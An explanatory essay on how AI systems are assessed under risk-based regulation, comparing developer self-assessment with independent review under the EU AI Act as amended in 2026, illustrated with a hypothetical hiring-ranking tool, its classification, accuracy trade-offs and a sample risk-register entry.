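# Self-assessment and third-party review of AI risks under risk-based regulation

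## What is checked, and who can check it

Risk-based regulation scales legal duties to the harm a system could do. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts its full set of duties on "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, education and law enforcement. It requires some transparency from a further group and leaves everything else unregulated. Somebody then has to establish whether each high-risk system meets its duties. Often the organisation responsible for the system judges its own compliance, which is called self-assessment. The alternative is third-party review by a body independent of both the system's builder and its user. Much of the argument over AI law concerns when self-assessment is good enough.

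Risk-based regulation is older than AI regulation. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers complained of over-regulation and wanted to direct scarce resources to where they mattered most. Regulators of food, banking and the environment adopted it. In European meat inspection, for example, farmers and abattoirs share information about food risks, and an animal or carcass that shows signs of a risk undergoes further examination. Fry lists five tasks that any risk-based regulator faces, drawn from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort cases into categories, and assign institutions and resources to those categories.

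Meat is comparatively easy to assess because a laboratory can test it for salmonella. Fry doubts that AI can be assessed the same way, because nobody can calculate the likelihood or size of the harm from some AI technologies, and any choice of which risks count reflects a view of whose interests matter. A regulator with too few staff must still rank its targets somehow, so this objection is hardly a reason to abandon risk-based regulation. But it makes the choice of assessor more important, since an assessor who cannot measure the risks must rely on judgement.

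### The people involved, and an example

In a hypothetical example, a software company has built a tool that ranks job applicants. It trained the tool's model on several years of old job applications and the ratings that managers later gave to the people they hired. A supermarket chain pays to use the tool to fill jobs in its stores. Each applicant uploads a CV and answers a questionnaire. The tool gives each application a score from 0 to 100, which the applicant never sees, and sorts the list by score. The chain's recruiters then call people from the top down until they have filled their interview slots.

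The software company is the developer (the "provider" in EU law), and the supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The applicants are the affected people, who have no contract with the developer, and many will not know that the tool exists. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law against the two companies.

The developer has the training data, the code and its own test results, but it cannot tell who applied to the chain's stores or who got a call unless the chain shares its records. The chain has those records but cannot see inside the model. An applicant has only their own application and perhaps a rejection email. The regulator has no information until it asks for some or somebody complains.

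### Procedure, requirement, effects

Someone assessing the ranking tool could be trying to answer any of three questions, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

An assessor can determine largely from documents whether a developer followed the required procedure by keeping technical records, running a risk-management process, and naming somebody to oversee it. A developer could do all of this conscientiously and still sell a tool that ranks people badly.

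An assessor can check whether the tool meets a requirement fixed in advance, for instance that it must select women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it selects men. Engineers call this conformity assessment, and it can miss risks that the requirement doesn't cover. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, even careful testing of the cord can't provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, the ranking tool could select men and women at equal rates while its questionnaire screened out applicants with a disability, or while its scores had no relation to job performance.

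The question of whether a tool's effects on people are acceptable has no natural pass mark, and a good answer to a narrower question can hide a bad answer to this one. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the facial-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a civil-liberties group's test method. That claim did not address the legal actions over how the company had obtained its photographs of faces.

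*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the American digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), places assessments on a scale from open exploration of possible harms to the measurement of one harm against one benchmark. Open exploration finds harms that nobody thought to specify, while narrow measurements are easier to compare and more likely to prompt action. Gender Shades, an investigation of software that guesses gender from faces, reported error rates by gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit that simple metric with pushing three large vendors to shrink the gaps. But even a narrow question can go unresolved. Bogen describes how the loan company Upstart and its fair-lending monitor reached an impasse over whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory lending model existed, because they could not agree on how to treat statistical uncertainty.

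What is checked tends to determine who checks it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. It also observes that proposals for impact assessments, which are documented studies of how a system may affect people, mostly call for the organisation to carry them out itself. External auditors therefore tend to check procedure and requirements, while the companies that want to use the tool answer the question that matters most to the applicants.

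### First, second and third parties

The terms for who does the checking come from product testing. In NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, the first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, and the third party is an independent body with no interest in the transactions between them. The software company does a first-party check when it tests its own ranking tool, and the supermarket chain does a second-party check when it tests the tool before signing the contract. A testing laboratory with no stake in the sale would do a third-party check.

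Writers on AI do not all use "third party" this way. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) count an auditor hired by the developer as a second party and reserve "third party" for those with no contract, such as journalists, university researchers and campaign groups. Raji and colleagues define a third-party audit as one by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. They note that investigations by journalists and academics, though important, do not conventionally count as audits. A consultancy that a software company pays to audit its tool is therefore a second party under the first definition and a third party under the second. Readers of a claim of "third-party" assessment need to know who chose the assessor and who paid. It is simplest to keep the NIST meaning, a check by a body independent of both developer and deployer,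 and to treat payment as a further threat to that independence.

NIST lists government separately from the three parties, as having a "unique role" where the requirements are regulatory. A private auditor works under a contract, sees what the contract or a statute entitles it to see, and delivers an opinion. A government body can have the legal power to enter premises, demand records and keep a product off the market. It also answers to the public, at least in principle, and does not need the developer's repeat business. But it usually lacks staff. Raji and colleagues, who surveyed audit systems in fields from nursing homes to children's toys, found that public inspectors more often respond to complaints or follow a rough ranking of risks than inspect everyone. A 2022 US bill on algorithmic accountability would have given the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection regulator,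 75 new posts for the work.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) proposes dividing audits of the most advanced AI between public and private bodies, based on nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that require only the model's answers. Public bodies might need hundreds of employees for this work in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, a scale the paper compares with nuclear safety. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, lists a wider range of current proposals: audits of particular uses, private verification organisations that certify models, government approval before release, and outside assessors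 stationed within AI companies. It also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

### What the developer knows and what an outsider needs

The developer of the ranking tool knows more about it than any outsider will. Its engineers know which old applications went into the training data, which versions they abandoned, and what customers have complained about. They can rerun a test in an afternoon. Bogen argues that this privileged access lets developers assess a tool more thoroughly than outsiders can, and that a good self-assessment produces documents that somebody else can examine later.

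The developer also has a reason to find few problems. A bad result delays a sale or costs money to fix, and internal assessors work for the company that would bear the loss. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which by their account dismissed internal researchers and blocked their criticism of large language models, which turned out to be central to the company's plans. Outright suppression is probably less common than selective assessment. Internal assessors choose what to examine, and they favour what they can measure and what worries customers and regulators. A company that makes software for police forces will study what officers need from it, but may never consult the people they stop.

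Some organisations try to reduce the conflict internally. Fry describes the model used in Australian financial regulation, where business managers own the risk, separate risk specialists challenge them, and a third function gives the board independent assurance every year. This helps, but everyone involved is still paid by the same firm. Firms also seldom share the results with outsiders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives this as one reason why outsiders do not find internal audits credible.

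An outside reviewer has less reason to be lenient than the developer, but has three needs that the developer does not. The first is access. Auditors with only "black-box" access can submit applications to the ranking tool and see the scores. They might discover that the tool gives lower scores to people with employment gaps, but they would struggle to explain why without the training data, and they could not tell how many real applicants it had hurt without the chain's records. Hartmann and colleagues consider this level of access insufficient. In every audit system outside AI that Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors had some way to get confidential information.

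Outside review also requires skill and enough resources to produce its own evidence. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, when assessing medical devices that contain AI, has largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. Reviewers must also be paid, and if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, part of the problem with self-assessment returns. These requirements make outside review expensive and hard to justify for every system. The US standards body ANSI lists a high risk from non-compliance among the circumstances that suit third-party testing, which applies the logic of risk-based regulation to the choice of assessor.

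An assessor can err by passing a harmful system or by blocking a sound one. Suppose that 10 of 100 hiring tools would do serious harm, and that an assessor stops 8 of them but also stops 9 of the 90 sound tools. Two harmful tools reach the market, and more than half of the 17 blocked tools were sound. Raising the pass mark might stop one more harmful tool but also another 15 sound ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence, and therefore more access, data or skill.

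Passing a harmful ranking tool mostly harms applicants, who may never learn why nobody called them. Blocking a sound tool harms the developer, which loses the sale and notices at once. A developer that assesses itself will therefore tend to err towards passing its tools. A public official whom newspapers blame for scandals but never for delays may err towards blocking them.

An independent assessor can still miss a risk by not testing for it. NIST has long run a regular test of commercial facial-recognition software and had no stake in its sales. But according to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years it therefore missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Gender Shades, a study by academics with no official role, had drawn attention to the problem first.

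### What the rules provide in twenty jurisdictions

Rule-makers have mostly chosen self-assessment. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues collected rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. They found 136 provisions that direct someone to test such a system or verify a claim about it. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party.

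These two figures overlap, because a rule that lets a company choose between self-assessment and an independent body counts towards both, so they are not shares of a whole. At least 60 provisions provide for self-assessment and admit no independent third party, even if all 30 that admit a third party also allow self-assessment. Thirty provisions place the duty to evaluate on a national authority.

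Schwab and colleagues chose twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), which excludes the United States and China. The sample includes Kenya, Peru, Japan and the United Kingdom, and counts the EU as one jurisdiction. The researchers selected for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they caution against generalising. Besides laws, they counted official guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed. A long guidance document can add a dozen provisions to the count while a short statute adds one; New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25. A law written only for hiring software would fall outside the study, so the study is evidence of how governments think about checking AI in general but provides little evidence about the invented ranking tool.

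Only 6 of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and 2 of those 6 apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. Where independent checks exist, they usually take place at certification, and governments have often borrowed them from an older regime. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, they come from the central bank's supervision of lenders and from the data-protection rules of Dubai's financial free zone. Most of the instruments name a kind of test but not the result needed to pass, so the company assessing itself decides that too. Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up a public body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds.

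## Deciding whether a system must be assessed, and by whom

Under the EU's AI Act, Article 6 determines whether a system is high-risk and so must be assessed. If it is, Article 43 determines whether the developer may assess it alone or must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess other companies' products. In July 2026 the EU amended both articles through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

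### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, and stand-alone AI that serves a sensitive purpose. An AI system in the first group is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product's law requires a third-party conformity assessment before sale. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that learns which floors are busy to cut waiting times is one only if its failure would endanger somebody. The Omnibus made this distinction explicit by excluding components that serve only purposes such as convenience or service efficiency.

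The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, and the EU is to write similar requirements into those products' own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

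Annex III covers the stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a specific use listed in the annex. Under employment, for example, the listed uses include recruiting or selecting people. Only the Commission can add uses to the list without a new law.

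Classification under both annexes depends largely on a system's "intended purpose", which the developer sets. Under the Act, that purpose is determined from the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a developer cannot market a tool for one thing and classify it as another. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to remove them from the intended purpose if the product's examples or positioning promote them. If a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its purpose.

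These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

### The exemption for listed systems

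A developer may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the use. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with hiring:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting applications into folders by store.
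- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A check on whether last month's interview choices differed from the usual pattern might qualify.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

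A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and give that document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have abolished this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. The developer still enters its identity, the system's name and purpose, and which of the four conditions it relies on. It no longer enters the countries where it sells the system or a summary of its grounds,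 so the public cannot see why a developer considers its tool "preparatory", for example. Entries for policing and migration systems are in a non-public part of the database.

The national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can challenge the developer's conclusion under Article 80. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification. If it disagrees with the developer, it orders the developer to comply with the high-risk duties by a deadline. The developer faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties. Article 80 provides no fine for a developer that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the developer's documents through the authority when they need them for their work.

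### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure. It works as a series of questions:

1. Does the system fall under a product law in Section A of Annex I? If so, the developer follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if Annex III lists the system too.
2. If not, is it one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III? If so, the developer needs a notified body, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them.
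3. Does it appear anywhere else in Annex III? If so, the developer uses internal control: it checks its own system against the requirements and declares conformity itself.

Most of Annex III falls under the third question, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and tools that help judges. Internal control is compulsory for these uses. A developer can hire an outside auditor, but the audit does not replace its own declaration. In the Act's recitals, the EU explained that it was limiting the role of professional certifiers, at least initially, because their experience was mainly in product safety. The Commission may later require notified bodies to assess some or all of these uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

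The biometric systems in the second question identify people at a distance, categorise them by protected characteristics, or recognise emotions. How they are assessed depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request by standards bodies in which companies take part, and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that follows one meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

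A developer of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied the relevant standards in full. It must use a notified body if no standards exist, if it has applied only part of one, or if the standard was published in the Official Journal with a restriction, in which case the notified body examines the restricted part. The Commission can write "common specifications" to fill gaps in the standards, and a developer that applies these also keeps the choice. A developer that needs a notified body may pick any of them, except that a public supervisory authority must assess systems for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions.

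Some product laws also let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied the harmonised standards for that product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself force the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Where one is needed, notified bodies that already assess the product may also examine the AI if their competence and independence have been checked. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

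For biometrics and products, the EU lets developers assess their own systems where a detailed standard leaves them less to judge, and otherwise requires an outside assessor. That is sensible, but the EU did not extend the principle to the rest of Annex III. A developer of hiring software assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, it must also work out what a general requirement, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, means for its product.

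A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in products under Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. Article 6 starts on the same dates, so a developer that relies on the exemption has until then to document it.

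In the regulation's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. It says that keeping the original date would have raised costs more than could be justified. The shortage of assessment bodies is a good reason to delay the rules for biometric systems and some products, but it cannot explain the delay for hiring tools, which need no notified body. The case for delaying the rules for hiring tools depends on the missing standards and guidance, and on the lack of an authority to supervise self-assessments.

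The Commission wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are not ready. In that case, unless the Commission has written common specifications, every developer of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body at about the same time.

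The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), takes a significant change to mean a substantial modification. A developer that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

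This exception gives developers a reason to release products before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. Software companies rarely do that for long, so the exception may cover fewer systems over time. But it could discourage a developer from fixing a flaw if the repair is large enough to bring the whole system under the Act.

### The hiring tool, and what would change its route

The ranking tool from the earlier example is not part of a product under Annex I, but its purpose, helping an employer choose whom to interview, is listed in Annex III. It profiles applicants by predicting how they would perform at work, so the exemption doesn't apply. It involves no biometric data. If the software company first sells the tool after 2 December 2027, the company must complete internal control beforehand, and no outside body has to review the tool. The supermarket chain has other duties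 as the deployer, but it doesn't have to carry out the conformity assessment.

Some changes would not affect whether the tool must be assessed, or by whom. If the chain's recruiters promised to read every application before calling anyone, that alone would not take the tool out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It would not help to split the tool into a module that extracts skills from CVs and another that scores them, and then claim that the first is merely preparatory. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. Applying a harmonised standard would make the developer's declaration easier to defend, but the developer would still make it alone.

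Other changes do alter the result:

- **The tool only files applications by store and job title.** It no longer evaluates anyone, so the developer can probably use the exemption. It documents its reasoning, registers the tool, and skips the conformity assessment.
- **The developer adds video interviews and software that estimates applicants' ages from their faces.** This is probably biometric categorisation by a protected characteristic. The developer then needs a notified body, unless it has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications.
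- **The video software infers applicants' emotions instead.** No assessment can make this lawful. The Act prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance counts recruitment as part of the workplace.
- **The customer is a city council.** If the developer first sold the tool before December 2027 and never changes it, a supermarket could use it indefinitely without any assessment. For a tool meant for councils, the developer and the council must comply by August 2030.

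The most awkward case is a supermarket chain that buys no hiring software, but whose recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking. If the chatbot's developer has advertised it for every kind of office work without ruling out hiring, the draft guidelines make the developer responsible for the assessment. But if the developer has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the chain has changed the system's purpose and takes on the developer's duties. The developer need not help with the assessment, because the Omnibus releases an original developer from sharing documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The chain would have to assess a model that it did not build and cannot inspect, so it would be wiser to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants.

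### Should developers classify their own systems?

The practical case for self-classification is strong. Someone has to classify systems before any other duty can apply, and most business software is far from high-risk. If officials had to approve every classification, harmless products would wait behind difficult ones, and small companies would suffer most. There are also too few assessors. The Omnibus created a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess, and among Annex III systems, only biometric ones have codes. No organisation could yet be designated to classify hiring tools, even if the EU required outsiders to do it.

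A developer gains more from deciding whether its tool must be assessed than from any later decision. By classifying the tool as exempt, it avoids the conformity assessment and the risk management, testing and record-keeping that the assessment would examine. Its customer avoids the duties of a high-risk deployer, so it has little reason to object. The applicants might object, but nobody has to tell them that the tool was classified. New York City's law on hiring tools similarly leaves employers to decide whether it covers them.

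Developers also have the weakest duty to keep records when they avoid the most obligations. A developer that accepts that its tool is high-risk must compile technical documentation and register the tool. A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and complete a short registration. A developer that decides its tool is not on the Annex III list need not document or register it, because those duties apply only to listed systems. It could sell a ranking tool as "workflow software", for example, and leave no file for an authority to request.

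The threat of punishment doesn't fully make up for this. An authority must first notice the tool, then find enough reason to doubt its classification, and then either prove that the developer meant to evade the law or give the developer time to comply. When the correct classification is unclear, a developer therefore risks little by choosing the lighter one and waiting.

The objection is weaker in clear cases. A company can hardly sell a tool for ranking people without advertising that function, and its advertisements are evidence of the intended purpose. A rival, a journalist or a trade union could compare the company's website with Annex III and complain to the authority. Because systems that profile people cannot be exempted, the company would then have few grounds for claiming an exemption.

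Tools that summarise CVs or highlight "relevant" experience are harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* suggests that a tool is likely to be high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career, and unlikely to be if its function is purely logistical or informational. A CV summary could fit either description. Its developer may honestly regard it as preparation for a human decision, yet an applicant could lose an interview because the summary left out two years of shop work. How often that happens depends on how recruiters use the summaries, which outsiders cannot learn from an advertisement.

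The developer's published grounds would have been most useful in those cases, so dropping the grounds from the register looks like a mistake. The developer must write down its reasoning anyway, and publishing a paragraph of it would take very little extra work. The shortage of assessors justifies letting developers classify first, but it doesn't justify keeping their reasoning from the public. Authorities can partly compensate by requesting the files behind a random sample of registrations each year. But they have no list of developers that placed themselves outside Annex III, and will probably learn of them only through complaints or their own searches.

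## Carrying out the developer's own assessment

Once the developer of the ranking tool accepts that its tool is high-risk, it must assess the tool before selling it. The procedure is internal control, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces from the AI Act in four short paragraphs. The developer must:

1. verify that its quality management system, meaning its written rules for building, testing and monitoring AI, complies with Article 17
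2. examine the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements
3. verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

The developer then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years.

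Annex VI doesn't require the developer to run new tests or write a report of the three checks. It doesn't specify who in the company should carry them out either, so the engineer who built the model may also approve it. The developer does nearly all the work, and exercises nearly all its discretion, when producing the documents that it then checks.

### The quality management system

In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, *Article 17* lists thirteen parts of the quality management system. They include procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The last is an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. The system must be proportionate to the company's size, and many small companies may simplify some of it.

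A company can have an excellent manual that nobody follows. The most useful way to do the first check is therefore to compare a recent release against the manual, looking at whether the required tests took place and whether the right person saw the results before the release date.

A European standard, EN 18286, should make self-assessment easier. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, it translates Article 17 of the AI Act into controls that a company can implement and audit. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published its own interim recommendations in its *Quality management system guideline*.

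### What goes into the technical file

The second check covers the seven requirements listed in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025): risk management; data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; transparency towards deployers; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents of the file, starting with the tool's purpose, its version and the other software it works with. The developer must also describe its main design choices, data and tests, and include test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. Later items, in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, include the tool's accuracy for particular groups, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why its performance metrics are appropriate. The last item matters because the developer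 chooses the metrics. Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. In July 2026 the European Union extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

### Data and the search for bias

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the tool's purpose. The developer must check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any biases it finds. It must also state what it assumes the data measure.

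That last duty is the difficult one for the ranking tool. The developer trained the model on managers' ratings and assumes that these measure job performance, though they may partly measure who got on with the manager. Ratings also exist only for people who got the job, so a test on past hires is weak evidence about the applicants the tool will turn away. The developer could ask the supermarket chain to spend a few months interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants. This would take the chain some time, but it would provide evidence that no calculation on the old data can.

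The developer decides what counts as "sufficiently" representative. If its old applications came from city stores and the chain is mostly rural, it must take that difference into account, but Article 10 sets no minimum number of rural applications.

Searching for bias can require sensitive data. The developer may test for differences by sex or age under ordinary data-protection rules, but ethnicity and disability belong to the "special categories" that EU law protects more strictly. Under Article 4a, which the EU added in July 2026, a developer may use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must not let other parties access the data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions protect applicants, but they may prevent a later inspector from rerunning the test. The developer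 should at least keep the test code, the totals for each group and its reasons for using the data.

### Accuracy and robustness

*Article 15* (European Commission) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The developer must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. *Recital 74* (Mishcon de Reya) adds that the level depends on the tool's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which narrows the developer's choice of level only a little.

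Suppose the developer tests two versions of the tool on 1,000 former hires, 500 of whom managers rated as good. Version A shortlists 300 people, including 240 good workers. Version B shortlists 500, including 350 good workers. Good workers make up 80% of A's shortlist and 70% of B's, so the chain wastes fewer interviews with A. But A misses 260 good workers, while B misses only 150. If the developer counts all correct decisions, including correct rejections, A scores 68% and B scores 70%. The developer could truthfully advertise either version as more accurate, depending on which measure it used. Article 15 does not settle whether wasting the chain's interviews matters more than denying interviews to good applicants.

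The developer also sets the threshold for passing. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates items that an assessor can simply tick from those that need judgement in context. It puts the suitability of accuracy thresholds in the second group.

The robustness requirement leaves even more for the developer to decide. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe that Article 15 supplies no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds for robustness. They argue that a developer must first specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against which changes. For the ranking tool, that aspect might be either an applicant's score or their place on the list. The choice matters because a small fall in score can lose someone an interview when many applicants have similar scores. The changes might include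 spelling mistakes, unusual CV layouts and foreign job titles. A developer that tested only spelling mistakes could report excellent robustness even if the tool misread every CV with Polish job titles.

If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, the developer must also guard against feedback loops. A tool that learns from the ratings of people it helped select will receive few examples that contradict its earlier choices.

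### Deciding which risks are acceptable

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the tool's life. The developer identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters treating a score of 50 as a pass mark against the instructions. Because supermarkets hire teenagers, the developer must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm applicants under 18.

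The developer must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, but it cannot use a warning in the manual in place of a feasible repair. The article covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

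The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the tool as a whole. Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgment or how much risk is too much. Under internal control, the developer decides. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" through proportionality and the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, that principle means reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This at least obliges a developer to list the reductions it rejected. But the developer, which pays for the reductions, still decides how much it is worth spending to prevent harm to applicants, such as a lost interview.

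### One entry in a risk register

Companies usually record these decisions in a risk register, with one entry for each hazard. In the example below, the chain interviews 4,000 people a year, and the developer is worried about applicants with gaps in their employment. The figures are invented.

| | Weak version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Bias against some candidates | The tool lowers a score because of an employment gap, so recruiters never reach the application |
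| **People exposed** | Applicants | Carers (mostly women), people who have been ill, former prisoners; about 600 a year would get an interview if the tool ignored the gap |
| **Evidence** | Tested; 70% accurate; no issues found | Limit set on 3 March: a gap may cost no more than 2% of shortlisted applicants their place. Test on 12 March: staff added an 18-month gap to 2,000 shortlisted applications, one at a time; 220 (11%) dropped off the list |
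| **Mitigation** | Recruiters make the final decision | Removed employment dates and retrained the model. Repeat test on 2,000 other applications: 24 (1.2%) dropped off. Accuracy fell from 70% to 69% |
| **Residual risk** | Low | About 7 people a year lose an interview, down from 66; allowing for chance in the test, probably no more than 11 |
| **Reason for acceptance** | Within the company's risk appetite | Below the limit. Ignoring length of experience too would save about 3 more interviews but cut accuracy to 63%. Head of compliance accepted; one data scientist objected (note attached). Review in six months with the chain's records |

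Nobody could prove the weak version wrong. Its accuracy figure covers all applicants together, so it doesn't measure accuracy for those with gaps. Leaving the final decision to recruiters doesn't work as a mitigation, because recruiters who start at the top of the list decide only on the applications they open.

The main advantage of the sound version is that others can challenge it. The developer chose the 2% limit and could have chosen 1% or 5%. The test also isolates the effect of the gap itself, but real carers may differ in other ways, such as saying on the questionnaire that they can't work evenings. That hazard needs its own entry in the register. Accepting a residual risk in the register also doesn't make it lawful, since a court could still find that the tool indirectly discriminates against women.

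### Safeguards a company can add by itself

A company can make an entry in its own assessment harder to manipulate without hiring an outsider. The simplest step is to assign the tests to someone who did not build the tool and whose pay does not depend on its sales. That person should report to an executive outside the product team and be able to delay a release. A small company may have nobody to spare, but engineers on two products could test each other's work.

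Article 9 already requires the developer to fix its criteria before testing, as "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the developer doesn't have to send them to anyone in advance, so it could run the test first and write the criteria afterwards. It should store the criteria in a time-stamped record that the builders can't edit, and log every test, including those it abandons. Repeated tests can mislead even honest people. If a tool has an even chance of passing a test, three independent attempts give it a seven in eight chance of passing at least once.

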